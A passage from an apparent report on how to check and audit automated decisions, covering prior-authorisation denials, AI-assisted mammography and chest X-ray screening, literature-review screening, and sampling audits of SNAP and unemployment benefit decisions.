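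Cofone and Strandburg propose that if a system makes far more errors of one kind than the other, the law should presume that its operator has to disclose more, unless the operator can justify the imbalance. They argue that operators can publish error rates without revealing trade secrets or helping applicants to cheat. For WISeR, that would mean publishing estimates of both wrong approvals and wrong denials for each contractor.

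### Signing without reading

The American insurer Cigna is the best-known example of doctors signing denials without reading the files. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. A computer had compared the diagnosis on each claim with the treatments Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches.

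If opening and reading a file takes at least a minute, an average of 1.2 seconds per file means the doctors can have read at most 2% of them. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services and doesn't use AI. It also said that the process doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. The patient has already been treated, but may still have to pay. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the practice to proceed and dismissed other claims.

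A doctor who sees only that two codes don't match can't notice an exception recorded elsewhere in the file, even with more time on the same screen. A reviewer who works from a summary has the same problem, because any fact that the summary omits or invents will be missing or wrong in the review too. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* recounts a Toronto Star report about an applicant for Canadian permanent residence who was refused after a review that used generative AI made up details of her job duties. The immigration department says its officers may not use generative AI when deciding applications.

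### When delay works as a refusal

The office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, describes a man named Edgerly whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. His WISeR request was denied on 4 March and approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. In statistics on final decisions, his case would count as a success.

Appeal figures would miss some patients who seek care elsewhere instead of waiting for authorisation. A doctor in New Jersey told KFF Health News that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time the authorisation arrived. An Oklahoma farmer who had driven ten hours for one injection said he might go to Kansas for the next.

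A deadline can encourage wrong refusals. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) notes that contractors often meet the three-day limit by issuing an initial denial, which forces the doctor to resubmit. Each answer is then on time, although the patient may wait for weeks. Measuring the time from the first request to the final decision would remove this incentive to deny.

Some of the delay comes from administrative faults rather than the decisions. Arizona doctors with an approval still had to wait for a tracking number before Medicare would pay, and Virtix's system let only the employee who had submitted a request follow it up. These faults can be fixed without changing how anyone reviews a denial. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* is more favourable about the online system in Texas, and the association's president called recent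 updates an encouraging sign.

### Files marked before anyone reads them

Canada's immigration software can't refuse a visa or recommend refusal, but it sorts applications before an officer opens them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study by University of Toronto researchers, compares the department's assessment of the system with thousands of Reddit posts in which applicants try to work out why officers treated their files as they did. The official documents stress transparency and human oversight, but applicants were inferring from one another's results how large a bank balance they needed.

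According to New Canadian Media, the study shows that sorting applications shapes their outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. Sorting could do this by changing what the officer expects. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once it carries a high-risk flag. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-resident application. An officer may be able to confirm in that time that a passport has expired, but can hardly weigh an applicant's ties to home against the flag.

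The department answers that its tools are mainly rules-based, work under human oversight and don't make or change decisions. Refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted their file, and that the records they can obtain don't clearly show whether it played a role. Applicants who don't know that the software flagged their file can't contest the flag when they ask for reconsideration.

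The Reddit posts are good evidence of what applicants understand and suspect, but they can't establish that sorting changed any decision, because applicants see only their own results and those others choose to post. The department could test this as the Dane County bail trial did, by hiding the software's sorting from officers in a random sample of files.

### How to tell whether reviewers really review

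The share of refusals that reviewers overturn puts a ceiling on their catch rate. In the invented benefits office, 400 of the 2,200 rejection recommendations are wrong, or 18%. If reviewers overturn only 44 of the 2,200, they can have corrected at most 44 of the 400 errors, which is a catch rate of 11%. In general, if *o* is the share of rejections they overturn and *q* the share that are wrong, then

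catch rate ≤ *o*/*q*.

The office can estimate *q* by checking a random sample in full. It can use the ceiling to identify reviewers who almost never disagree, but a high overturn rate doesn't prove that reviewers are good.

The time spent per case is also better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. The benefits office's reviewers need 3 minutes to check a stated ground, so 2,200 rejections take at least 110 hours. If the computer logs record only 60 hours, reviewers can't have checked every ground. If they record 200 hours, reviewers had the files open for long enough but may not have been reading them the whole time. The average can also hide both careful reviews and instant signatures, so the office should look at the shortest times separately and record which documents the reviewer opened.

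The most direct test is to add *seeded errors* to the queue, which are files with a known right answer and a wrong recommendation. Suppose the office adds 50 false rejections over several months and reviewers correct 40. Their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The office should also add some correct rejections, because a reviewer who overturned everything would otherwise score 100%. The seeded errors have to be about as difficult and as rare as real ones, since people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the files are copies of closed cases, no applicant is waiting for the result.

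CMS could test human review in WISeR by taking requests that independent physicians agree are sound, attaching a plausible reason for denial to each, and counting how often each contractor's clinicians reject that reason. CMS would have to hide which requests were planted, because contractors could otherwise review only those carefully and keep signing off on the rest.

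## How is review arranged where wrongly clearing a case is the costly mistake?

In WISeR, a clinician must review every denial because a wrong one can leave a patient untreated. Cancer screening instead needs safeguards on clearances, because wrongly clearing a woman after a mammogram gives a tumour time to grow, while wrongly recalling a healthy woman puts her through more tests. Screening finds cancer in only about 5 to 7 of every 1,000 women, so nearly all clearances are right, and most of the work is reading images that show no disease. A programme can therefore save much time only by spending less of it on the images its software clears, where a mistake does the most harm.

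### A marked spot and an empty image

When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at that spot. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that the ease of this check may be one reason why AI helps doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. When the software finds nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole examination to confirm the result. In Germany, an examination consists of four images, two of each breast.

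*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) measured reading times at German screening sites. The study covered 461,818 women, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI software from Vara, a company that employs some of the paper's authors. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong in one of the most suspicious examinations, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious region marked.

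The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a normal tag, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. So a marked spot didn't make the whole review quick, probably because the alert came only after a full reading and the radiologist then had to reconsider. The difference in effort is clearer in the time spent per cancer found. This table covers the women screened with AI and assumes one reading per examination at the mean reading time:

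| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Mean reading time | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Total reading time | 1,678 hours | 1,970 hours |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Reading time per cancer found | 84 hours | 71 minutes |
| Women recalled per cancer found | 95 | 6 |

Reading the cleared examinations is worthwhile only if finding one more cancer justifies 84 hours of a radiologist's time and about 94 needless recalls. A programme with enough radiologists might accept that, but one with a backlog of doubtful examinations could find about 70 cancers by spending the same 84 hours on those. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the cleared examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%.

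The 20 cancers are only those that a radiologist found. When women were screened without the AI viewer, the software still tagged their examinations, but nobody saw the tags. Radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 of these examinations tagged "normal", or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when at least one reader used the viewer. The gap could be due to chance, to how radiologists chose when to use the viewer, or to less careful searching after they saw the tag, as seems to happen with readers in laboratory studies.

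### One reader or two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) reduced the reading of low-risk examinations without ending it. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe how the software's risk score, from 1 to 10, determined who read what:

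- for scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the examination without the software's marks;
- for scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read it with the marks;
- for a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks.

Radiologists recalled the women with the highest 1% of scores unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

Every examination kept at least one reader, so the number of readings couldn't fall by much more than half. If a tenth of examinations get a second reader, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a saving of 45%. The trial's saving was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, which also gives the detection rates below. The other results come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

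| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings. The trial tested the marks and the allocation of readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

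### Two years to learn of a miss

*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after screening found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the main evidence of wrong clearances, but they take a long time to appear. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the final results came out in January 2026.

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening doesn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its aim, but it didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at a more advanced tumour stage (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

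Only some interval cancers are reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases. If the same share applied in Sweden and only the visible cancers depended on the reading, a 20% rise in interval cancers would mean a 64% rise in visible cancers that readers had missed. A programme could therefore miss many more cancers without its interval cancer rate rising much.

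Software also has trouble with these cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader.

MASAI's gain in sensitivity comes mostly from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, radiologists using AI therefore found about one cancer per 1,000 women that would have gone undetected for at least two years with standard screening. Some of these may be slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced later, and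 others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The Norwegian study also tested a newer version of the software, 2.1. If a screening programme updates its software every year or two, it will have replaced the version that cleared a woman before it learns that she had an interval cancer.

### Leaving cleared mammograms unread

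A programme can save much more than half of its readings only by leaving some examinations without any reader. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes a Spanish study of over 30,000 women in which software cleared low-risk examinations on its own and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, the workload fell by more than 60% and detection rose by over 15%, but recalls also rose by about 14%. The researchers called for continuous monitoring of the software if radiologists stop reading so many examinations.

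Sossavi, Roy and Molière pooled 13 studies of AI in cancer screening. Designs that used the software to decide how many people should read an examination cut initial readings by 44 to 70%, with about the same number of cancers found and 11% fewer recalls. Most of the studies were simulations on old images. In one simulation, the software cleared roughly half of the examinations without a reader, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women. A programme would have to weigh that loss, about one cancer in 20, against what its radiologists could do with the time saved.

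### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some software for chest X-rays can report an image as normal with no radiologist involved. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, review 11 studies of such software, including a large programme in Moscow run by their own group. The figures for Moscow and for a study in India show why a "miss rate" needs a denominator:

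| | Moscow | India |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 575,549 | 1,012,851 |
| Cleared by software | 315,491 (54.8%) | 1,010,825 (99.8%) |
| Abnormal images among those cleared | 290 | 1,011 |
| Share of cleared images that were abnormal | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Share of abnormal images that the software missed | 0.1% | 33% |

In both places, about one cleared image in 1,000 was abnormal. The Indian software had this low error rate even though it missed a third of all abnormal images, because only 0.3% of the images were abnormal. If it had cleared every image, 99.7% of its clearances would still have been right.

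The Moscow programme cut costs by 43.7% over five months. The review lists no false alarms for it among more than half a million images, which looks almost too good. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the overall certainty of the evidence as low.

Hospitals can expect to save less reporting work because more of their patients are ill. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a Dutch hospital study, 29% of images were normal and the software could identify half of those, so it would have removed about 15% of the reporting work. The review by Vasilev and colleagues reports that the same study sorted 53% of images, which is a reason to be careful with the review's average of 42.3% across studies.

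*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a *silent trial*, in which software processes current cases but nobody acts on its output. The software and the radiologists agreed that an image was normal in 18.5% of cases. Many of the apparent misses were errors in the comparison data, because another program had misread the radiologists' reports. Experts removed 412 such errors, leaving 31 clinically significant misses, an estimated miss rate of 0.05%.

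Counting misses also doesn't show how serious each one is. In a Danish study of 1,961 patients, reported by the Radiological Society of North America, the software's misses were on average more severe than those of radiologists. Software could therefore miss fewer cases than radiologists and still cause more harm.

UK law doesn't allow AI to report normal chest X-rays autonomously, because a human operator has to sign off each report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, want the law to change once there are agreed safety standards, but they describe several difficulties. Doctors don't agree on what counts as "normal", especially in older patients or after surgery. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a further scan even if the X-ray is normal. Radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may also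 become less sure of what a normal one looks like.

### Papers that nobody sees again

Researchers who write a *systematic review* try to find every study on a question. They first screen titles and abstracts, often with two people judging each paper, and then read the remaining papers in full. Vasilev and colleagues began with 327 records, excluded 311 after screening and read 16 in full. They then dropped five that covered only one disease. Full reading corrected those five wrong inclusions, but it couldn't correct any wrong exclusions, because nobody read the other 311 papers in full.

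The costly mistake here is a wrong rejection, whereas in mammography it is a wrong approval. In both settings, the costly mistake is the one that ends the examination of the case.

How cautious the first stage should be also depends on how long the later stage takes. If reading a paper in full takes 20 minutes, and the team would spend 20 hours to avoid losing a relevant one, it should keep any paper with more than a 1 in 60 chance of being relevant.

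*Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* (Hu, Tomini and colleagues, 2025) tested AI screening on 2,000 papers from a measles review. Human screeners had kept 37.7% of these papers. One AI model judged each paper and a second looked for a different answer. If they disagreed, several models voted. People corrected the system on 100 to 300 papers to refine its instructions.

After that, with no further human screening, recall was between 84.2% and 88.9%, depending on the model. When people checked the papers on which the models disagreed or had low confidence, recall was between 86.4% and 95.3%, depending on how many papers they checked. Getting the better results therefore saved less work. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

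If recall means the share of relevant papers that the system keeps, as it should, then a recall of 88.9% would lose 84 of the 754 relevant papers. But the fully automatic figures for recall are identical to those for accuracy, which happens when researchers average recall over relevant and irrelevant papers. If Hu and colleagues did this, 88.9% is the share of all papers that the system sorted correctly, and it could have lost more or fewer than 84 relevant papers.

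A less accurate tool can be the better choice if more of its mistakes reach a reviewer. When the models had to decide whether measles was the "main focus" of a study, they were right 87.4% of the time. When they had to decide only whether the study reported on measles, accuracy fell to 81.1%. But the second wording worked better once human review was added, because the models disagreed more often and so more of the doubtful papers went to a person.

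### How much can go unread?

The rarer harmful cases are among those the software clears, the less reviewers gain by reading them. In the German study, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 examinations with a normal tag. In the invented benefits office, one approval recommendation in 39 is wrong, so good results from mammography don't justify leaving that office's approvals unchecked.

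The software can be allowed to flag too many cases if a later stage checks them, but those checks burden someone. A researcher spends some time reading a wrongly included paper, while a healthy woman who is needlessly recalled has further tests and perhaps a biopsy. A screening programme therefore can't lower its threshold for recall as freely as a review team can lower its threshold for keeping papers.

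| | What corrects a wrong flag or inclusion | What reveals a wrong clearance or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Further imaging or a biopsy, within the same screening round | An interval cancer or the next screening, up to about two years later |
| Chest X-rays | A radiologist's reading | Later illness, if someone connects it with the image |
| Papers for a review | Reading the full text | Usually nothing |

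How quickly a programme can reduce human reading depends partly on how long mistakes take to discover. In mammography, where this takes two years, keeping one human reader for every examination limits the harm while evidence accumulates, and a silent trial can test new software without exposing anyone to its mistakes. When a paper is wrongly excluded from a literature review, no later event will reveal the error, so the team has to check some of the exclusions itself before publishing.

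## How can the decisions nobody reviewed be audited?

A benefits office has to check some of its own decisions to find the errors that outcomes and appeals don't reveal. It can estimate how many there are by having experienced staff fully check a random sample of closed cases. Every case has the same chance of being chosen, so the sample should contain about the same share of errors as the rest. If staff picked files that looked odd, the share would probably be higher.

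The method works only where a careful check can still establish the right answer, so it suits benefits claims but not refused loans.

### How many files to open

Suppose auditors check 300 approvals and find no errors. Some of the other approvals may still be wrong, but probably not many. If a share *p* of all approvals is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an upper limit with 95% confidence, the auditors look for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

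(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers check a random sample of *n* decisions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the rate below about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%. The size of the archive has little effect on these limits if the sample is a small part of it, but it does affect how many people a given error rate represents. An error rate of 1% would mean 78 people among 7,800 approvals and 78,000 among 7.8 million.

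In the invented benefits office, 2.6% of approvals are wrong, so 300 files would contain about eight errors. To estimate an error rate to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the office needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*².

For 2.6% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 960 cases, or 240 hours at 15 minutes each. It assumes an unlimited number of files. Because there are only 7,800 approvals, the office can divide *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/7,800, which reduces the sample to 855 cases and 214 hours. Halving the margin would take about 2,570 cases and 640 hours. Checking every approval would take 1,950 hours.

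An audit of 855 approvals would find only about 22 of the 200 false ones, so it is a poor way to correct individual mistakes. But the office can use the results to judge whether the software needs changing and whether reviewing approvals would be worth the cost.

The same margin takes much more review for rejections, because *p*(1 − *p*) grows as *p* approaches 50%. With 18% of rejections wrong, estimating the error rate to within one point would take nearly 1,600 of the 2,200 files. Estimating it to within five points takes about 210 files, or 52 hours, which is enough to show that the office has a serious problem.

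### Dividing the sample between flagged and unflagged files

Many offices already have staff check the files that software flags as suspicious. Those checks show how often a flag is right, but not how many errors the software misses.

In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a small language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and labelled each as remote or not. The text of the postings supported about 95% of the remote labels, so anyone who checked only those postings would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

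The missed postings also differed from the ones the model caught. The model missed 45% of the shortest remote postings and 63% of the longest, which tended to be for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared. A benefits office therefore can't assume that the errors it misses resemble the ones it catches. For example, its software might catch most mistyped wages but miss most undeclared jobs.

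An earlier study sampled 1,000 San Diego job postings at random, but people read only the 26 that software had labelled remote. Nine of those were not remote. Nobody read the other 974, so the number of remote jobs among them is unknown.

To divide a sample, Farahat uses a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each group gets a share of the sample in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of the errors within it. For a simple error rate, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Suppose the benefits office flags the riskiest tenth of its approvals, and that tenth contains half of the false ones:

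| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 780 | 7,020 |
| False approvals | 100 | 100 |
| Error rate | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| Spread | 0.334 | 0.119 |
| Size × spread | 261 | 832 |
| Share of the sample | 24% | 76% |

Flagged files get more than twice their proportional share of the auditors' work, but three quarters of the work still goes to unflagged files. With this division, a sample of about 750 files gives the same precision as 960 would otherwise, which saves about 50 hours. Both sample sizes are before the correction for a finite archive.

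The office doesn't know these error rates beforehand, so it has to start with a pilot. Farahat recommends reading 150 to 300 records from both groups. If the pilot finds no errors among the unflagged files, the office shouldn't enter a spread of zero, because the formula would then allocate no further audits to that group. Farahat instead uses the rule of three to set a minimum.

The largest group in the LinkedIn audit contained 28,500 postings with no label and no word that suggested remote work. After the early readings, up to 3.3% of them, or about 940, could still have been remote. Readers eventually checked 336 and found no remote jobs, which lowered the upper limit to 0.9%, or about 250.

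Farahat also shows that wrong flags can do more damage than misses when the thing sought is rare and the misses are random. But an auditor has to read some unflagged records to find out whether those conditions hold.

### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers call this kind of audit an *elusion test*. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document, and software sorts the collection so that people don't have to read all of it. Reviewers then read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. This estimates *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

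Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents and lawyers find 9,000 relevant ones among the rest. Reviewers read 300 of the discarded documents and find nothing relevant, so elusion is below 1%. That sounds reassuring, but 1% of 900,000 is another 9,000 documents. The lawyers may have found only half of what they were looking for. The share found is

recall = found/(found + elusion × discarded).

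To show that recall is at least 90%, the lawyers have to establish that they missed no more than 1,000 relevant documents, which means an elusion rate of at most 0.11%. By the rule of three, that takes a sample of about 2,700 documents with no relevant ones in it.

Low elusion can therefore accompany poor recall when relevant documents are rare. This happened with the Indian chest X-ray software, which missed a third of all abnormal images. In the benefits office, where the search is for ineligible applicants, elusion is the share of approvals that went to ineligible applicants, which is 2.6%. Recall is 90%, because the software rejected 1,800 of the 2,000 ineligible applicants. An office should publish both figures.

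### Food aid: separate audits of payments and denials

States audit approvals and refusals separately in SNAP, the US food aid programme. Each month, every state draws one random sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits it denied, suspended or terminated, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*. The department, which oversees the programme, then reviews some of each state's sampled cases again.

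For households that receive benefits, state auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information. They count a payment as wrong only if it is off by more than a set amount, which was $56 a month in fiscal year 2024. The error rate for 2025 was 10.62%, of which overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33 (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*). The errors came to $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

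For SNAP denials and terminations, auditors calculate a *case and procedural error rate*, which was 38.34% in 2025 according to *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026). A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, the household received a late or unclear notice, or the office skipped a required step. In 2023, the overall rate was 44.5%, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. That 17% is the closest figure SNAP publishes to a false rejection rate.

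The rate is a share of denials and terminations, not of eligible people, and it includes correct denials with a faulty letter. It therefore can't support the claim by the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) that in states with a rate above 50%, more than half of eligible applicants and participants had wrongly lost or been refused benefits. The rate also isn't comparable with the payment error rate, which is a share of dollars.

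But the rate leaves out some people whom SNAP should have helped. FRAC points out that if an applicant misses the interview because nobody answers the phone, auditors treat the denial as correct. This group could be large, since CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants is denied for not completing the process, not for being ineligible.

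From October 2027, states will pay 5% of benefits if their payment error rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. States at or above 13.33% get a delay of a year or two, so some of the least accurate states will pay nothing at first. States face no such charge for a high error rate on denials, though they may have to write a corrective action plan. In 2018, Congress abolished the bonuses for good performance.

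| 2025 fiscal year | Payment error rate | Error rate on denials and terminations | Share of benefits the state would pay in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.47% | 6.19% | 0% |
| Kentucky | 4.70% | 38.92% | 0% |
| Massachusetts | 12.49% | 15.69% | 15% |
| New Mexico | 16.81% | 17.04% | 0% (delayed) |
| Georgia | 15.21% | 75.23% | 0% (delayed) |

FRAC notes that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero. Kentucky would owe nothing, although auditors found fault with 39% of its denials and terminations. Massachusetts would owe about $350 million, although it handles denials and terminations far better than Kentucky does.

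Bergh and Rosenbaum say that some states have tried to reduce errors by making SNAP harder to get, and that participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed. States reported an error rate on denials of 36.38% for October 2025 to March 2026, down from 40.22% a year earlier, so the audits don't show that denials have become less accurate. The total number of wrongful denials could still have risen if states denied many more people, and the error rate doesn't cover anyone who gave up before applying.

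The error rates for denials can also change abruptly. Ohio's rose from 34% to 69% within a year, while Oklahoma's fell from 70% to 18%. One badly worded letter could cause a jump like Ohio's, because every denial that used it would count as an error.

The payment error rates also depend partly on which cases are sampled. States review about 50,000 cases a year, or about 1,000 each, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. The federal page *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives a margin of error of 0.49 points for a national estimate published in 2023, and a single state's margin must be wider because its sample is smaller. With Nebraska's rate at 5.90%, the random choice of files could determine whether the state has to pay about $20 million.

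### Unemployment insurance

The US Department of Labor runs a similar audit of unemployment benefits, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. States draw random samples of paid claims and three separate samples of denials, grouped by the reason for denial: too little past pay, the way the job ended, or continuing conditions such as being available for work. Separate samples make sense because the errors differ. Past pay can mostly be checked against records, whereas deciding whether someone had good reason to resign takes judgement.

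Audits of paid claims are also more thorough than audits of denied claims. For a paid claim, investigators check everything that affects the claimant's eligibility for the sampled week, and contact the claimant and employers. For a denied claim, they examine only the ground for the denial. These audits correspond to the benefits office's 15-minute and 3-minute checks. The shorter check can't show whether a wrongly denied claimant met the other conditions.

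States have to sample at least 150 denials of each type a year. If 10% of a type's denials are wrong, a sample of 150 gives a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way, which is enough to notice a very bad year but not a gradual decline in accuracy.

| Audit | What auditors check | What a high error rate means for the state |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP payments | Eligibility and amount, with a new interview | Paying 5, 10 or 15% of benefits, with some delays |
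| SNAP denials and terminations | Decision, notice, procedure and timing | A corrective action plan |
| Unemployment payments | Everything that affects the sampled week | Missing a federal target of under 10% |
| Unemployment denials | The ground for the denial | No comparable target |

Federal law doesn't make states pay a share of unemployment benefits based on their error rate. States fund regular benefits through taxes on employers, so a state's fund loses money when it pays a claim wrongly and saves money when it wrongly denies one. In both programmes, the financial pressure is mainly to avoid false approvals.

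### Errors that leave no trace in the file

An auditor who only rereads a file will miss anything the applicant left out, so SNAP's auditors interview households again. Their records show how often the missing information matters.

Chohlas-Wood used those records in the simulation of checks before payment. Checking AI flags alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below a 6% error rate, and adding ordinary review raised that to 26. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after reviewers had checked every flag. Even if the AI flagged every error visible in the documents, checking flags alone would bring only 21 jurisdictions below 6%. If it could also detect income that applicants hadn't reported, all 27 would fall below 6%.

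The combined method could bring every jurisdiction below 6% except the District of Columbia, partly because reviewers who had checked a flag didn't look for other errors in the same case and so could miss them. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers search the other parts of flagged cases, the District reached the target, but most other places had to spend more.

The simulation used public audit records, which leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so the error rates in the records were lower than the official rates in 52 of 53 jurisdictions. The records also contain no denials, so the simulation couldn't count wrongful denials.

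### Checking the auditors

Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the error rate below 1.25% instead of 1%. If they also report an error in 1% of correct files, then in a sample of 960 approvals they will report about 20 of the 25 real errors and 9 that don't exist. The office would conclude that 3.0% of its approvals were wrong, when the true figure is 2.6%.

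Seeded cases can measure both weaknesses in auditors, as they can in reviewers. The office can then correct its estimate:

true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate).

Here the corrected error rate is (3.03% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), or 2.6%. Its accuracy depends on the seeded errors. If the 80% comes from only 50 of them, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.1%, before allowing for chance in the audit sample.

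Seeded cases contain only the errors that somebody thought of, so they can't reveal a new kind of fraud. If a seeded case is a copy of an old file, auditors also can't telephone the applicant, so the case tests how well they read documents but not how well they investigate. Because the office decides how many errors to plant, it can't use seeded cases to estimate how common real errors are.

Testers can also submit fictitious applications to an automated system. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office invented 12 applicants for subsidised health insurance, and the federal marketplace approved 11 of them. The test showed that false identities could get through, but not how many real applicants had used one.

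Auditors can also disagree about what counts as an error. The two readers in Farahat's audit, a person and a language model, agreed on only 67 to 73% of postings at first, mostly because they defined remote work differently. A written rule settled most of the disagreements. About half of the remote postings that the software had missed didn't say where the work took place, so Farahat calculated the results twice, once counting these postings as errors and once not. A benefits office could do the same. If 25 of its 960 sampled approvals were wrong and auditors couldn't settle another 20, it should report an error rate between 2.6% and 4.7%.

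The information auditors see may influence their judgment. The link between pay and the human reader's judgments of which job postings were remote was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this result suggestive because the comparison covered only 200 postings. An auditor who knows that a colleague approved a claim might search less carefully for a defect. The office can guard against this by hiding the original decision and mixing approvals and rejections in one queue.

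Hiding information doesn't help if the auditors' employer benefits from a low error rate. SNAP's auditors work for the states whose errors they count. In September 2015 USDA's inspector general reported weaknesses in the system, and the department's memo *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate* refers to a number of states "engaged in biased practices". After reviewing the states' audit systems, USDA decided not to publish a national payment error rate for 2015 or 2016. The new penalties give states a much stronger reason to undercount. New Jersey, with a rate of 6.86%, would save about $100 million by getting below 6%.

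## What makes a recommendation quicker to check?

A reviewer at the benefits office needs 15 minutes to confirm an approval, partly because the word "approve" doesn't show where the evidence is. The software has already read the file, so it can list a finding for each of the five requirements and quote the passage behind it, such as "resident since 2019 (tenancy agreement, page 2)". The reviewer can then check five positive claims against their passages instead of checking a single claim that nothing is wrong.

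If this cuts the time to check each requirement from 3 minutes to 1, reviewing all the approvals takes about 640 hours instead of 1,930, and reviewing all the rejections takes about 63 instead of 190. About 90% of the hours saved are on approvals.

### One finding per requirement

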